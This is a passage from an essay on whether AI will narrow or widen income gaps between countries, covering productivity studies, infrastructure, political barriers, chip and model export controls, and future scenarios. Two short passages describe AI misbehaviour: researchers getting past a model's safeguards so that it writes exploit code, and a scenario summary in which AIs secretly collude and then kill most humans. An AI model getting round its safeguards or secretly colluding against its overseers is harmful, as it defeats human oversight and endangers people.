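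Schooling seems to matter for more than the work that educated people do directly. Imam and Temple find that countries with below-median human capital took 79 years on average to leave the lowest productivity group, compared with 28 years for those above the median. They don't claim that schooling caused the difference. Countries with better schools also tend to have better managers, banks and civil servants, any of which might be the cause.

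Imam and Temple think AI could raise a country's chance of leaving the lowest group if it made foreign methods easier to understand, test and adapt, rather than mainly helping people who are already skilled. Even doubling the chance from 11.4% to 22.8% would leave an expected wait of 22 years, down from 44. Reducing the wait to ten years would require a 50% chance.

A large gap might also prevent countries from learning at all. In Parello and Venturini's model in *Knowledge gaps, convergence, and growth*, firms must pay to adapt foreign technology, and the cost rises as their country falls further behind. Using data on 179 economies, the paper estimates that countries benefit from frontier knowledge only if their capital per worker is at least about a quarter of the US level.

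That threshold would be dangerous during a detachment window because a country could fall below it without losing any capital. A country with a third of American capital per worker is safely above it, but would drop below it within three years if American capital grew ten percentage points a year faster than the country's own. AI could also lower the threshold by making adaptation cheaper. The data end in 2019, so they can't show which effect would be larger.

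### Whether advice is enough

Experiments with firms suggest that some of the missing knowledge is ordinary. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave free management consulting to large textile companies near Mumbai. The consultants taught factories to record defects, maintain machines regularly and track stock. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year. Many owners hadn't known about these practices or hadn't believed they would be profitable.

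Human consultants are expensive, and an AI could give similar advice to every factory in India at once. But a 17% improvement would only have reduced Clark's sixfold gap to about fivefold.

In Kenya, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners an AI mentor on WhatsApp, based on GPT-4. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports no effect on average. Owners whose businesses had been doing well did about 15% better, while those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8% worse. The struggling owners seem to have asked for help with harder problems, where the advice was less useful.

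GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models give much better advice. Their responses can also include follow-up questions and warnings that a plan is unaffordable. The experiment is still a warning that the same tool can widen the gap between strong and weak firms. Imam and Temple fear the same will happen between countries.

Simple technology can work very well when information is all that's missing. Imam and Temple give the example of fishermen in Kerala, who began using mobile phones to compare prices at different markets before deciding where to land their catch. They already had boats, fish and buyers. Simple technology could likewise give a Congolese farmer a weather forecast, but it couldn't provide a road.

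### Why infrastructure keeps its own pace

Ethiopia began building the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam, Africa's largest hydroelectric power station, in 2011 and inaugurated it in 2025. Construction was bound to take years because the builders had to pour millions of cubic metres of concrete and fill a reservoir from seasonal rains. But it took longer than necessary, partly because a military-run company was so slow to install the turbines that the government cancelled its contract in 2018. Egypt's opposition also made it hard to borrow abroad, so Ethiopia raised most of the money at home.

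Better engineering could have saved some of this time, but it wouldn't have changed Egypt's mind or made the rains come sooner.

The International Energy Agency estimates that new grid infrastructure often takes five to 15 years to plan, permit and build, compared with one to five years for a solar or wind farm. A power line has to cross land belonging to hundreds of people, any of whom can delay it. A factory gains nothing from a new power station until there is also a line, a substation and a road for delivering the transformer.

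Low-income countries still have much basic infrastructure to build. Only 45% of their people had electricity and 20% had recently used the internet, according to figures in the Center for Global Development's *A New Industrial Revolution* that are now a few years old.

Infrastructure also has to earn enough to keep working. A 2016 World Bank study of 39 African countries found that only Uganda and the Seychelles had power sectors that covered their full costs. Utilities elsewhere lost electricity to theft and poor equipment, and governments kept prices low because voters like cheap power. Ministers probably already know that prices have to rise, so AI advice to raise them would add little.

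People can sometimes go around a failing grid. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024, according to the energy research group Ember, equivalent to more than a third of the capacity of its national power system. Families, farmers and factory owners bought most of them because Chinese panels had become cheap and grid power was expensive and unreliable. No ministry planned it. (A gigawatt of panels produces much less electricity than a gigawatt of gas turbines, and none at night.)

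Pakistan's solar panels are the best evidence that better technology can get past bad institutions, and they worked because they depended so little on the institutions and infrastructure around them. AI could design more equipment like this, such as solar-powered pumps or machines that a village mechanic can repair, but it would be much harder to design a container port that works without roads.

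### Rulers who would lose from growth

Some governments have refused useful technology. Austria's Emperor Francis I opposed steam railways because he feared they would bring revolution. Russia had only one short railway before 1842, when Britain already had well over a thousand miles of track. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson tried to explain such decisions in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006).

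They argue that new technology makes a country richer but can also weaken its rulers, for instance by creating wealthy merchants or bringing workers together in cities. A ruler who expects to lose power this way may prefer to keep control of a poorer country.

In a stripped-down version of their model, a ruler who stays in power with probability p under the old technology and q under the new one accepts the new technology if:

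q × (1 + g) > p

Here g is the proportional increase in the ruler's income. The table uses invented numbers, in which his present income is 100 and the new technology raises it by 50%.

| Ruler | Chance of survival without it | Chance with it | Expected income without it | Expected income with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure king | 99% | 97% | 99 | 146 |
| Insecure king | 80% | 50% | 80 | 75 |
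| Elected prime minister | 30% | 25% | 30 | 38 |

The paper's main result is that rulers block development when they face little political competition and the new technology threatens their hold on power. Among a secure king, an insecure king and a prime minister, only the insecure king blocks the technology, because the secure king has little to fear from it and the prime minister will probably lose the next election anyway.

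Foreign enemies can change the insecure king's decision to refuse railways. If refusing them makes an invasion more likely and cuts his chance of survival from 80% to 60%, he will build them. Russia lost the Crimean War in 1856, partly because it couldn't move troops and supplies to the front, and then started building railways in earnest.

Ordinary companies can block technology too. El Economista's column *El eterno enigma del crecimiento económico* (2026) observes that established firms with very large profits often use their political power to obstruct innovation by challengers. It also reports a recent study in which most broad policy reforms weren't followed by faster growth, which is evidence against the hope that AI could speed up growth just by recommending the right reforms.

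Institutions can change, however. *Converging to Convergence* found that poor countries' policies, institutions and schooling had moved substantially closer to those of rich countries since 1990. If their incomes have stopped converging anyway, either these improvements take longer to work or they matter less than economists thought.

### Two Koreas

Korea is the clearest test of how long politics alone can sustain an income gap. When the United States and the Soviet Union divided it in 1945, the two halves had the same language and much the same culture, and the North had most of the heavy industry and electricity. The Bank of Korea now estimates that average income in the South is nearly 30 times that in the North. Most of the gap has opened since about 1970, so average income has grown around six percentage points a year faster in the South than in the North for more than half a century.

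Lack of information can't explain the economic gap between North and South Korea. From 2004 to 2016, South Korean companies ran factories at Kaesong, just north of the border, where around 50,000 North Koreans worked with southern equipment and managers. The North Korean government fenced off the site and didn't let the factories' methods spread.

North Korea is an extreme case, since sanctions and military spending have also kept it poor. But its government has adopted some technologies. It has built nuclear weapons and a mobile phone network, and its hackers steal large amounts of cryptocurrency. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that North Korean operatives had used its Claude models to get and keep remote programming jobs at American companies. The operatives' wages help fund the government. The state therefore already benefits from AI, while most North Koreans have no access to the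 internet.

Eastern Germany narrowed its gap with the west quickly after reunification removed the political barrier. According to the German government, economic output per person in the east rose from 43% of the western level in 1990 to 75% in 2018. At that speed, half of the gap closes in about 18 years, far faster than in any of the estimates for poor countries. This progress required a complete change of government and well over a trillion euros from the west, neither of which anyone is offering Mali, and the gap still hasn't closed.

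### Countries that refuse AI themselves

A region can also fall behind because its own government or public doesn't want AI. Cases from 2025 and early 2026 range in length from two days to several years.

| Place | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | Nearly all internet access | 2 days in 2025 |
| Indonesia | The chatbot Grok | About 3 weeks in 2026 |
| South Korea | New downloads of the DeepSeek app | About 10 weeks in 2025 |
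| European Union | Apple's AI features on iPhones | About 5 months, until spring 2025 |
| Illinois | Therapy provided by AI | Since August 2025, with no end date |
| US East and Gulf Coast ports | Fully automated cargo handling | Until at least 2030 |

The shortest refusals mostly concerned privacy or offensive content, which the supplier could address. South Korea's privacy regulator objected to how DeepSeek handled personal data, and the app returned after the company changed its policies. Indonesia blocked Grok because people were using it to make sexual images of others without their consent, and readmitted it after receiving assurances. Apple held back its own product in Europe, citing the EU's competition rules.

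Refusals to allow AI or automation last longest when they protect people's work, and a supplier can't end them by changing its privacy policy. American dockworkers went on strike in October 2024, and the six-year contract they won bans fully automated equipment. Illinois allows licensed therapists to use AI for administrative work, but not to let it treat patients.

Bans on software are also easy to evade. When Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Many Italians had found ways around the block. Ports could not evade a ban on automated cranes this way, because they could not install the cranes secretly.

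Even if the frontier were growing at 20% a year, a ten-week delay would widen the income ratio by only 4%. At the same growth rate, a six-year delay across the whole economy, not just the docks, would roughly triple it. Refusal is therefore a serious risk mainly when it applies to robots and whole professions. So far, the clearest examples are in rich countries, where workers have unions and more to lose.

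### What superhuman planners could do

Superintelligence would weaken many of these barriers if they are really shortages of competent people. Clark's mills may have lacked good supervisors, and African power companies lack engineers, accountants and people to check meters. An AI could do most of that work itself, which would be a much bigger change than advising the people who do it now.

An AI planning a national power grid could use satellite images to estimate where demand will grow, choose routes that cross the fewest farms, draft the permits, negotiate with each landowner in their own language, and check every invoice for fraud. It could also decide what to build first. *Four Policy Shifts to Drive African Economies Towards Convergence* (Dabalen and Morisset, 2026) argues that African countries have often got the order wrong on skills, food, power and public finance, and that the sequence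 matters as much as the investment. An AI that got the order right could achieve more with the same budget.

AI could also speed up training. In 2024 the World Bank tested a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria in which students practised English with an AI tutor. Their test scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, which the researchers compared to nearly two years of ordinary schooling. The students had computers, teachers and a working connection, so the result wouldn't transfer directly to a village without them. It still suggests that human capital might no longer take 32 years to improve. The Center for Global Development also suggests that AI tutors could train engineers in poor countries well enough to attract advanced manufacturers.

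If robots become capable and cheap, they could also build the power lines. They could work at night and would reduce the need for experienced construction crews. The first robots would have to come from abroad, but after that each could help install the equipment for the next.

The last part of the reply is that faster growth would make refusing new technology too damaging. At 2% growth, a country that shuts it out for ten years ends up 18% poorer than it would have been, but at 20% growth it ends up more than 80% poorer. Its best workers would leave, and its army would face much better-equipped neighbours. Even the Taliban, who cut off Afghanistan's internet in September 2025 after complaining about immorality, restored it two days later, when flights and banks had stopped working.

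This argument is strong against the barriers of skill and management but weaker against political ones, because competition only threatens a ruler who has rivals strong enough to exploit the country's weakness. Russia feared Britain and France. Mali's neighbours are about as poor as Mali and might be just as slow to adopt AI. North Korea has been losing an economic competition for half a century, but its nuclear weapons have protected the government from the consequences.

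Whoever controls a ministry also controls the AI that runs it. In September 2025 Albania gave the title of minister to an AI system called Diella and put it in charge of public procurement, so that nobody could bribe the official awarding contracts. Within months, Albanian prosecutors accused senior officials at the agency that had developed Diella of rigging tenders. Even if the software worked as intended, people still decided what information it received and whether to follow its recommendations.

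### Better tools for the ruler

AI could also make bad governments more secure. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues studied Chinese local governments' purchases of facial-recognition software. Unrest in an area led its government to buy more of the software, and unrest then fell. The companies that won these contracts went on to develop more products, including commercial ones, so at least in this case, repression and technical progress reinforced each other.

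In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, that finding implies that AI could lift the political barrier to growth by making the ruler much harder to remove. Suppose AI police raise the insecure king's chance of surviving industrialisation from 50% to 90%. His expected income with the new technology would then be 135, more than he could make by refusing it, so he would stop blocking it. The country's GDP might catch up while most of the income went to the ruler.

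Rulers have historically needed their people as soldiers, taxpayers and workers, which gave even selfish ones some reason to build schools and clinics. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's 2025 essay series "The Intelligence Curse" compares the loss of this reason to the resource curse, in which governments that live on oil or minerals can neglect everyone who doesn't produce them. If robots did the work and the policing, a government could neglect nearly everyone.

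Oil states also show that neglect isn't inevitable. Norway shares its oil wealth widely, and ordinary Saudis are far richer than Malians. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and a country may be much less likely to become one once its government has AI police.

AI might also help the opposition. Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei found that mobile phone coverage in Africa made protests more common during economic downturns. AI could help citizens detect theft from public accounts or organise without a party. But a government can buy more computing power than its critics, control the network they use and switch it off before an election. Whether AI helps the government or the opposition more would depend on how much of that advantage the government had before AI arrived.

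### Signs that the barriers are giving way

The most direct evidence would be more countries leaving the lowest productivity group. If 30 countries are in that group, three or four would leave in five years at the historical rate. If AI doubled that rate, about seven would. Seven in a single five-year period could still be chance, so economists would need at least ten years to be reasonably sure. They would also have to rule out other causes, such as higher copper sales.

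Researchers could get an answer sooner with a modern version of Clark's study. They could compare factories with identical machines in Ethiopia, India and the United States, before and after AI took over scheduling and maintenance. If output per worker in the three countries became more similar, AI would be supplying the ability that used to be missing when machines were moved abroad. It would also be a good sign if badly run firms began to gain as much from AI advice as well-run ones, which they didn't in Kenya.

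The key measure of progress on infrastructure is the number of years between a government's decision to build a power line and the day the line carries electricity. Falling design costs alone wouldn't shorten this time enough, because design is rarely the reason a line takes 15 years. Utilities would also have to start covering their costs, or the new lines would decay like the old ones.

Political barriers are harder to measure because a government can welcome AI but block uses that threaten its power. Counting chatbot users is a weaker test of these barriers than checking whether governments allow independent AI audits of public contracts and whether those audits lead to prison sentences.

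## Whether leaders can shut other regions out

A poor country with a reliable power grid and a willing government could still stay behind if nobody would sell it AI. Such refusals would make the gap permanent only if every country and company able to supply AI kept refusing for decades. Davidson's scenario, in which a bloc outgrows the rest of the world by keeping its technology from spreading, would require the same sustained refusal by every supplier.

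Governments and companies have so far kept the most capable AI models from most foreigners for weeks or months, and the best chips from China for years.

### Access, weights, chips and know-how

A leader can withhold access to its models, their weights (trained parameters), the chips that run them, and the know-how and machines that people develop with AI.

Access to AI models is the easiest thing to cut off. When someone in Lagos uses Claude or ChatGPT, the question goes to computers that the company controls, and only the answer comes back. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that the weights of such models never leave the United States, even though people use the models worldwide. The company can therefore stop serving Lagos within hours. But its customers there can switch to other models, so they lose only the capabilities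 that those models lack.

A model's weights are a file, so anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model without permission. A developer can withhold the weights as long as it keeps the file secure, but nobody can take them back once the developer or a thief publishes them. American export law has a category for model weights. According to Reddie, the government isn't currently enforcing it, and it hasn't applied to open-weight models because nobody can contain them after publication.

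A chip ban takes effect more slowly than cutting off access to AI models, because the excluded country keeps the chips it already has, and these go on working for years. But a chip ban is harder to get around, because a large data centre needs tens of thousands of chips and the few that get past the ban add little. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls can only work where there are physical chokepoints, since officials can track an object with a serial number but not a copy of a file. This is right about published weights but less convincing about hosted models, because the company's own servers are a chokepoint too.

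Chipmaking is the best evidence that exclusion can lengthen a lag. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship its most advanced chipmaking machines to China. TSMC, the leading chipmaker, began mass-producing 7-nanometre chips in 2018, and SMIC, its main Chinese rival, was making similar ones about three years later. TSMC moved on to 5 nanometres in 2020, and the best chips SMIC was known to make still fell somewhat short of that at the end of 2025, so the lag had grown from about three years to more than five.

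Know-how is the hardest to hold back, because so many people have it and every product reveals some of it. Britain banned skilled textile workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of textile machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had trained in a Derbyshire cotton mill, left for America in 1789 with the designs in his head, and a mill in Rhode Island was using them by the end of the next year. A century later English firms sold their machines to mills in Bombay, but those mills got far less out of them than New England mills did, for reasons other than exclusion.

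A company can refuse to export a machine built with AI, such as its newest robot, just as it can refuse to export a chip. But once it sells the robot anywhere, foreign engineers can take it apart to learn how it works.

### American chips and Chinese customers

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed how strict the restrictions are several times. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the earlier rules, and that summer it allowed them again. In December it agreed to allow sales of the H200, which is much better than the H20 but not as good as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

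The US cleared some Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 AI chips, but few chips had been delivered by mid-July 2026. In May, the Commerce Department had cleared about ten companies and none had received any chips, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far."

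The US government had just approved the sales, so the chips' absence from China does not show that it was keeping them out. The Chinese government may have been just as responsible. In September 2025 China's internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip because the government wanted them to use Chinese ones.

Companies headquartered in China still brought Nvidia $7.9 billion in the three months to 26 July 2026, about 8% of its revenue, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). That doesn't contradict Kessler, because the figure is based on where customers have their headquarters, not where their chips are, and it includes products other than the H200. But it does suggest that keeping chips out of China doesn't necessarily keep them from Chinese companies.

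Chinese companies also get some chips despite the controls. At the July hearing, Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, complained that the department's guidance seemed to let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips they had obtained without a licence. Kessler replied that such companies should report the violation themselves. His department hadn't added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to S&P Global (2026). The department was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

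By November the policy seemed to be changing again. Tao and Chi (2026) report in *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* that Washington was tightening limits on advanced chips and on access to computing overseas. They write for Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with reasons to describe American policy as hostile.

In January 2025 the Biden administration announced the "diffusion rule", the closest America has come to sorting the whole world by access to AI. It would have let 18 allies buy chips freely, set limits for about 120 countries, and blocked sales to China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes. Most of Africa would have faced limits, but a buyer there could still have ordered up to about 1,700 top chips a year without counting towards its country's limit. That is far more than most African companies could afford.

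That May, the Trump administration dropped the rule before most of it took effect. Kessler told the committee that it would have hindered the global AI ecosystem and that he didn't think it was worth replacing. A few days earlier, the government had loosened its controls on the United Arab Emirates. The UAE had much more to bargain with than Malawi would, because it is rich, friendly with Washington and eager to build data centres.

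### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners, for finding and fixing weaknesses in software.

Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the requirement applied both inside and outside the United States, and to the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged on, so it switched off both models for everyone.

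The government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government never published the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the letter's legal basis is odd. One of the two provisions it cited concerns military intelligence in a list of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, yet the order covered every foreigner, regardless of country or occupation.

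On 26 June the government partly retreated, letting a list of American companies and government agencies use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees. A Nigerian engineer at one of those companies could now use the model, but an equally qualified engineer at a bank in Lagos could not. On 30 June the government withdrew the licence requirement altogether. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic promised in return to address the models' security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models.

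Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, but at that point only a set of American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company was still negotiating access for its international partners.

This would have failed as an attempt to put Americans ahead of foreigners, because nearly all Americans also lost the models for the first two weeks. Foreigners also kept every other model they had been using. Anthropic tested several of these, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that they could spot the same weaknesses and write the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, and the tests covered only the behaviour that Amazon reported, not everything Fable 5 can do.

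The order did show how quickly a government can cut off access. It took one letter and a few hours, and Kessler told Congress that his department hadn't needed to consult other agencies. He added that AI companies now know the department has tools "to limit the dissemination of the models". If the US government wanted to exclude foreigners for years, it could give companies time to set up identity checks so that Americans kept their access.

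### Who gets the best models first

Most of the recent delays came from companies releasing models in stages, sometimes at the government's request. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, to a select group of companies to help them strengthen their defences against hackers (News Anyway, *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks*, 2026). The public first got a model of that class about two months later with Fable 5, which came with blocks on many questions about cybersecurity and biology.

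In June, OpenAI similarly offered GPT-5.6 Sol first to partners the administration had approved, at the government's request. But the company said such limits "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

An executive order from the same month makes this kind of release more likely. Under its voluntary terms, companies would show their models to the government up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access.

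Few of these arrangements name the countries they leave out. The clearest division, for Mythos 5, was between approved American organisations and everyone else, so Britain and Japan were treated the same as Mali. China and Russia also face a lasting exclusion. Anthropic and OpenAI don't sell to users there, and since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused companies elsewhere that are controlled by owners in those countries. Other countries have mostly had to wait, though those with no large technology companies or allies in Washington will usually be among the last to get access.

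Waiting for access to a model does less harm when its benefits arrive in a product. If Microsoft uses Mythos 5 to find and fix a security flaw in Windows, a hospital in Bamako gets the fix in its next update. But if a local company wrote the hospital's software, flaws in it stay unfixed until someone there can use a similar model.

### How far behind the free models are

For most poor countries, the best protection against exclusion is an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put the lag at four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. These tasks make officials most nervous about releasing models.

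If the lag stays that short, nobody can keep a given level of AI from the rest of the world for even a year, which would be a serious problem for any plan to shut other regions out permanently.

The lag might not stay that short, because both estimates date from a period when nearly anyone could use the leading closed models. Developers of open models can train them on a rival model's answers, as Davidson noted. If American companies kept their best models to themselves for a year, imitators would have less to learn from, and outsiders wouldn't know how far behind they were.

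Countries that rely on open-weight models also need developers to keep releasing them. Chinese companies make many of the strongest ones and could stop, either because they wanted to charge for their models or because the Chinese government had become as worried about misuse as the US government. That would leave China no further behind than before, but a country like Mali might suddenly be years behind.

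A country that downloads a model still needs chips to run it. Suppose America can run ten million copies of the best model, and a country under a chip ban can run 100,000 copies of one that is four months older. The two models would get similar test scores, but America would have a hundred times as many AI workers. Chip controls could therefore limit how much a country uses AI even if open weights kept its models only a few months behind the best.

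### Reasons to sell and reasons to withhold

Governments withhold AI mainly because they fear what others will do with it. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help a hacker as well as a bank, and chips used to design medicines can also be used to design missiles. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* presents two views of when this risk justifies a ban. One is that banning exports of a model that does only what rival models already do hurts American companies and their foreign customers without stopping a determined enemy. The other is that nobody can "un-export" a capability after it has spread, so a government that waits for proof that a model is uniquely dangerous may act too late.

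Both views are reasonable, but the second supports delay more than permanent exclusion. If someone will publish a similar model in four months, a ban delays access by four months, which is long enough to repair a lot of software but far too short to keep a region poor.

Rivalry gives governments a motive for longer bans and makes China the main target. But rules written with China in mind can easily cover countries that are not rivals, and the order on Fable 5 covered Mali too. Sellers may also refuse more than the law requires. When Nvidia set up a board committee on export controls in November, Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology institute in Beijing, told Global Times that it might lead the company to restrict itself. A supplier worried about where its chips will end up has little reason to study the paperwork for a small order from Mali instead of refusing it.

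Money is the main reason to sell chips to China. Customers headquartered in China bring Nvidia about $32 billion a year at the July quarter's rate. Jensen Huang, who ran the company until he resigned in November 2026, lobbied for years to be allowed to sell to them. Business Today's *Nvidia's China dilemma* reports his argument that restrictions could strengthen Chinese competitors. The Chinese experts in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) likewise say American pressure could speed up the move to domestic chips.

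Huang and the Chinese experts both want the restrictions lifted, so their agreement is weak evidence by itself. Their argument is still plausible, because a Chinese company that can't rely on Nvidia will buy from Huawei, which can spend the money on better chips. The growing lag at SMIC suggests that the controls have held China back so far, but they may also be helping Huawei become a supplier that can eventually make them ineffective.

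AI companies face the same problem. Critics of the Fable 5 order said it gave Chinese open-source developers time to catch up, according to NDTV Profit. A German bank that lost access to the model overnight would have strong reason to keep an alternative ready, and that alternative might well be Chinese.

Governments also use AI to win allies. In July 2025 President Trump ordered his administration to promote packages of American chips, models and applications abroad, to keep other countries from depending on Chinese ones. Chinese companies give many of their models away. Firms also spread AI for commercial reasons. Anthropic, for example, has announced a deal to supply Claude to 50,000 employees of Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, across 56 countries.

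Keeping the rest of the world out would require all of these suppliers to refuse at the same time. Suppose, for illustration, that five companies could each supply a good model, and that each has a 90% chance of refusing in any given year. If they decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is 59% in the first year and about 0.5% over ten years. If two governments decide for all five companies, and each independently has a 95% chance of refusing in any given year, the chance that both refuse for all ten years is 36%.

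A poor country's access to AI is safest while many suppliers are competing. It is still fairly safe if only America and China are competing, because either would be glad to win a customer from the other. They are much more likely to shut each other out than to agree to shut out a country like Mali. The danger for Mali would be much greater if one of them won, since the winner would no longer have to compete for allies.

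### When four months becomes a long time

An 18-day ban or a four-month lag does almost no economic damage at today's growth rates. The table shows the ratio of the leader's output to the follower's if a delay in getting AI delayed output by the same amount of time.

| Growth at the frontier | 18 days behind | 4 months behind | 7 months behind | 3 years behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 1.001 | 1.007 | 1.01 | 1.06 |
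| 20% a year | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.7 |
| Doubling every year | 1.03 | 1.26 | 1.5 | 8 |
| Doubling every 4 months | 1.11 | 2 | 3.4 | 512 |

Binder estimates that a fully automated economy would double roughly every year, and the fast end of the range in his longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, is doubling every four months. Most economists don't expect growth anywhere near either rate. Even at those rates, a four-month lag would at most double the leader's relative output. That would matter a great deal in a war but is small next to the existing gap between America and Mali. The frightening figures in the last column require a lag of years.

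A lag of months could grow into a lag of years if AI took over AI research, because the AI researchers would need chips. If a leader's AI sped up its research tenfold, while a follower with far fewer chips only doubled its speed, then after one year the leader would have made ten years of progress at the old pace, and the follower two. A follower that began four months behind would then need more than four years, at its doubled speed, to reach the point the leader had already reached. If it had as many chips as the leader and also sped up tenfold, its lag would shrink to 12 days.

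(This assumes that the follower can't copy anything and that more chips really do mean faster research. Nobody knows how strong the second effect would be.)

The timing of a ban therefore matters as well as its length. Chip controls that seem to achieve little in 2026 could have a very large effect if research sped up while they were still in force. That effect would also take years to undo, because the excluded country would have to build data centres and power stations after the ban ended, whereas restoring access to a hosted model takes a day.

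### What successful exclusion would look like

The clearest sign that leaders can shut other regions out would be a lag that grew over several generations of models. For each new leading model, researchers could count the months until someone in an excluded country could run an equally capable one. If the count went from four months to eight and then to 16, exclusion would be working. One long delay would prove little, since it might only mean that one Chinese company had stopped publishing its weights. The count should start when the developer first uses the model internally, not when it releases it. Otherwise, the lag will look shortest when companies are holding the most back.

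The lag in AI would also have to extend to production. China is the best test case, because it is the main target of the controls and already has the factories, engineers and electricity to use whatever AI it gets. If Chinese carmakers and drug companies took longer and longer to match products that American firms had developed with AI, the controls would be holding back production as well as AI test scores. If Chinese models fell further behind but Chinese factories didn't, the controls would have failed to hold back the production that makes people rich.

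Economists could learn whether limits on sales hold countries back from a rule that treated similar countries differently. If America let Kenya buy freely but limited sales to Tanzania, and Kenyan firms then pulled steadily ahead of Tanzanian ones, the limit would be a likely cause. Output in Mali would be a poor test, because Mali would probably fall behind even if everyone were willing to sell to it.

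## Why scenario writers usually depict one outcome for the whole world

Descriptions of life after superintelligence usually aren't broken down by country, unlike most statistics on chips, power lines and chatbots. Scenario writers say whether humanity dies out, flourishes or loses control of its future, but rarely whether this happens in Mali at the same time as in the United States.

### Five well-known sets of scenarios

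The physicist Max Tegmark described 12 "aftermath" scenarios in *Life 3.0* (2017). In one, a benevolent AI runs the world, and in another, an AI keeps some humans like animals in a zoo. He compares the scenarios in a table, using criteria that include whether humans exist, are in control and are happy. These three criteria are about humans in general.

Places do differ in a few of Tegmark's scenarios. His benevolent dictator divides the Earth into sectors devoted to things like art, religion or pleasure, and people move to whichever they like. In his "libertarian utopia", some zones ban superhuman machines, and people there live much as we do now, but more comfortably. These differences reflect what people prefer, and no sector is poor because the technology hasn't reached it yet.

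*AI 2027*, the scenario Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, has two endings. In the first, American and Chinese AIs secretly agree to replace themselves with a single system that serves them both. Robot factories spread from the two countries to special economic zones around the world, poverty ends, and most people live on a luxurious basic income. In mid-2030 the AI releases biological weapons in major cities and kills nearly everyone.

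The second ending includes more regional detail. In February 2028, people in Africa, South America and the Middle East realise with some alarm that their regions matter less and less in the world. By 2029, poverty has disappeared even in developing countries, "thanks to UBI [universal basic income] and foreign aid". From around 2030, countries join a world government that uses the United Nations' name but that the United States clearly controls.

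In one sentence of the scenario a gap opens between regions, and in another, set about a year later, poverty ends. The world could afford this. Around 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, and giving each of them another $3 would cost about $0.9 trillion a year, less than 1% of what the world produces now. But the scenario leaves out why rich countries would suddenly pay this, and what happens to relative incomes. Mali could eliminate poverty while Britain went from being 25 times as rich as Mali to 200 times.

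In July 2026 Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a plan for avoiding both endings. It calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction". Under the plan, the United States and China agree to prevent an intelligence explosion and delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some of the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that other countries join as observers with almost no vote, and in return get data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. He calls this a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI anyway.

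Kokotajlo gives a better reason to expect other countries to keep up. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), he said that if nobody sets off an intelligence explosion and developers publish their research, other companies and countries will naturally catch up. This is a good argument about AI models but a weaker one about incomes, which also depend on roads, machines and electricity.

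In a footnote to the scenario, quoted by a reader below the announcement, world output grows about 200-fold in the 2030s and "real wealth for the average human" grows by the same amount. But the average would grow 200-fold even if every extra dollar stayed in California. The footnote relies on a "citizen's dividend" to spread the money. Alexander puts the dividend at $25,000 per person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. He describes it as the electorate's response to AI taking most white-collar jobs, which sounds like a policy for Americans. He doesn't say how large the observers' share would be.

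RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) does distinguish between countries. It describes eight futures, which differ in how centralised AGI development is and in which states gain power from it. It covers mainly the United States and its rivals, and distinguishes them by power more than by living standards.

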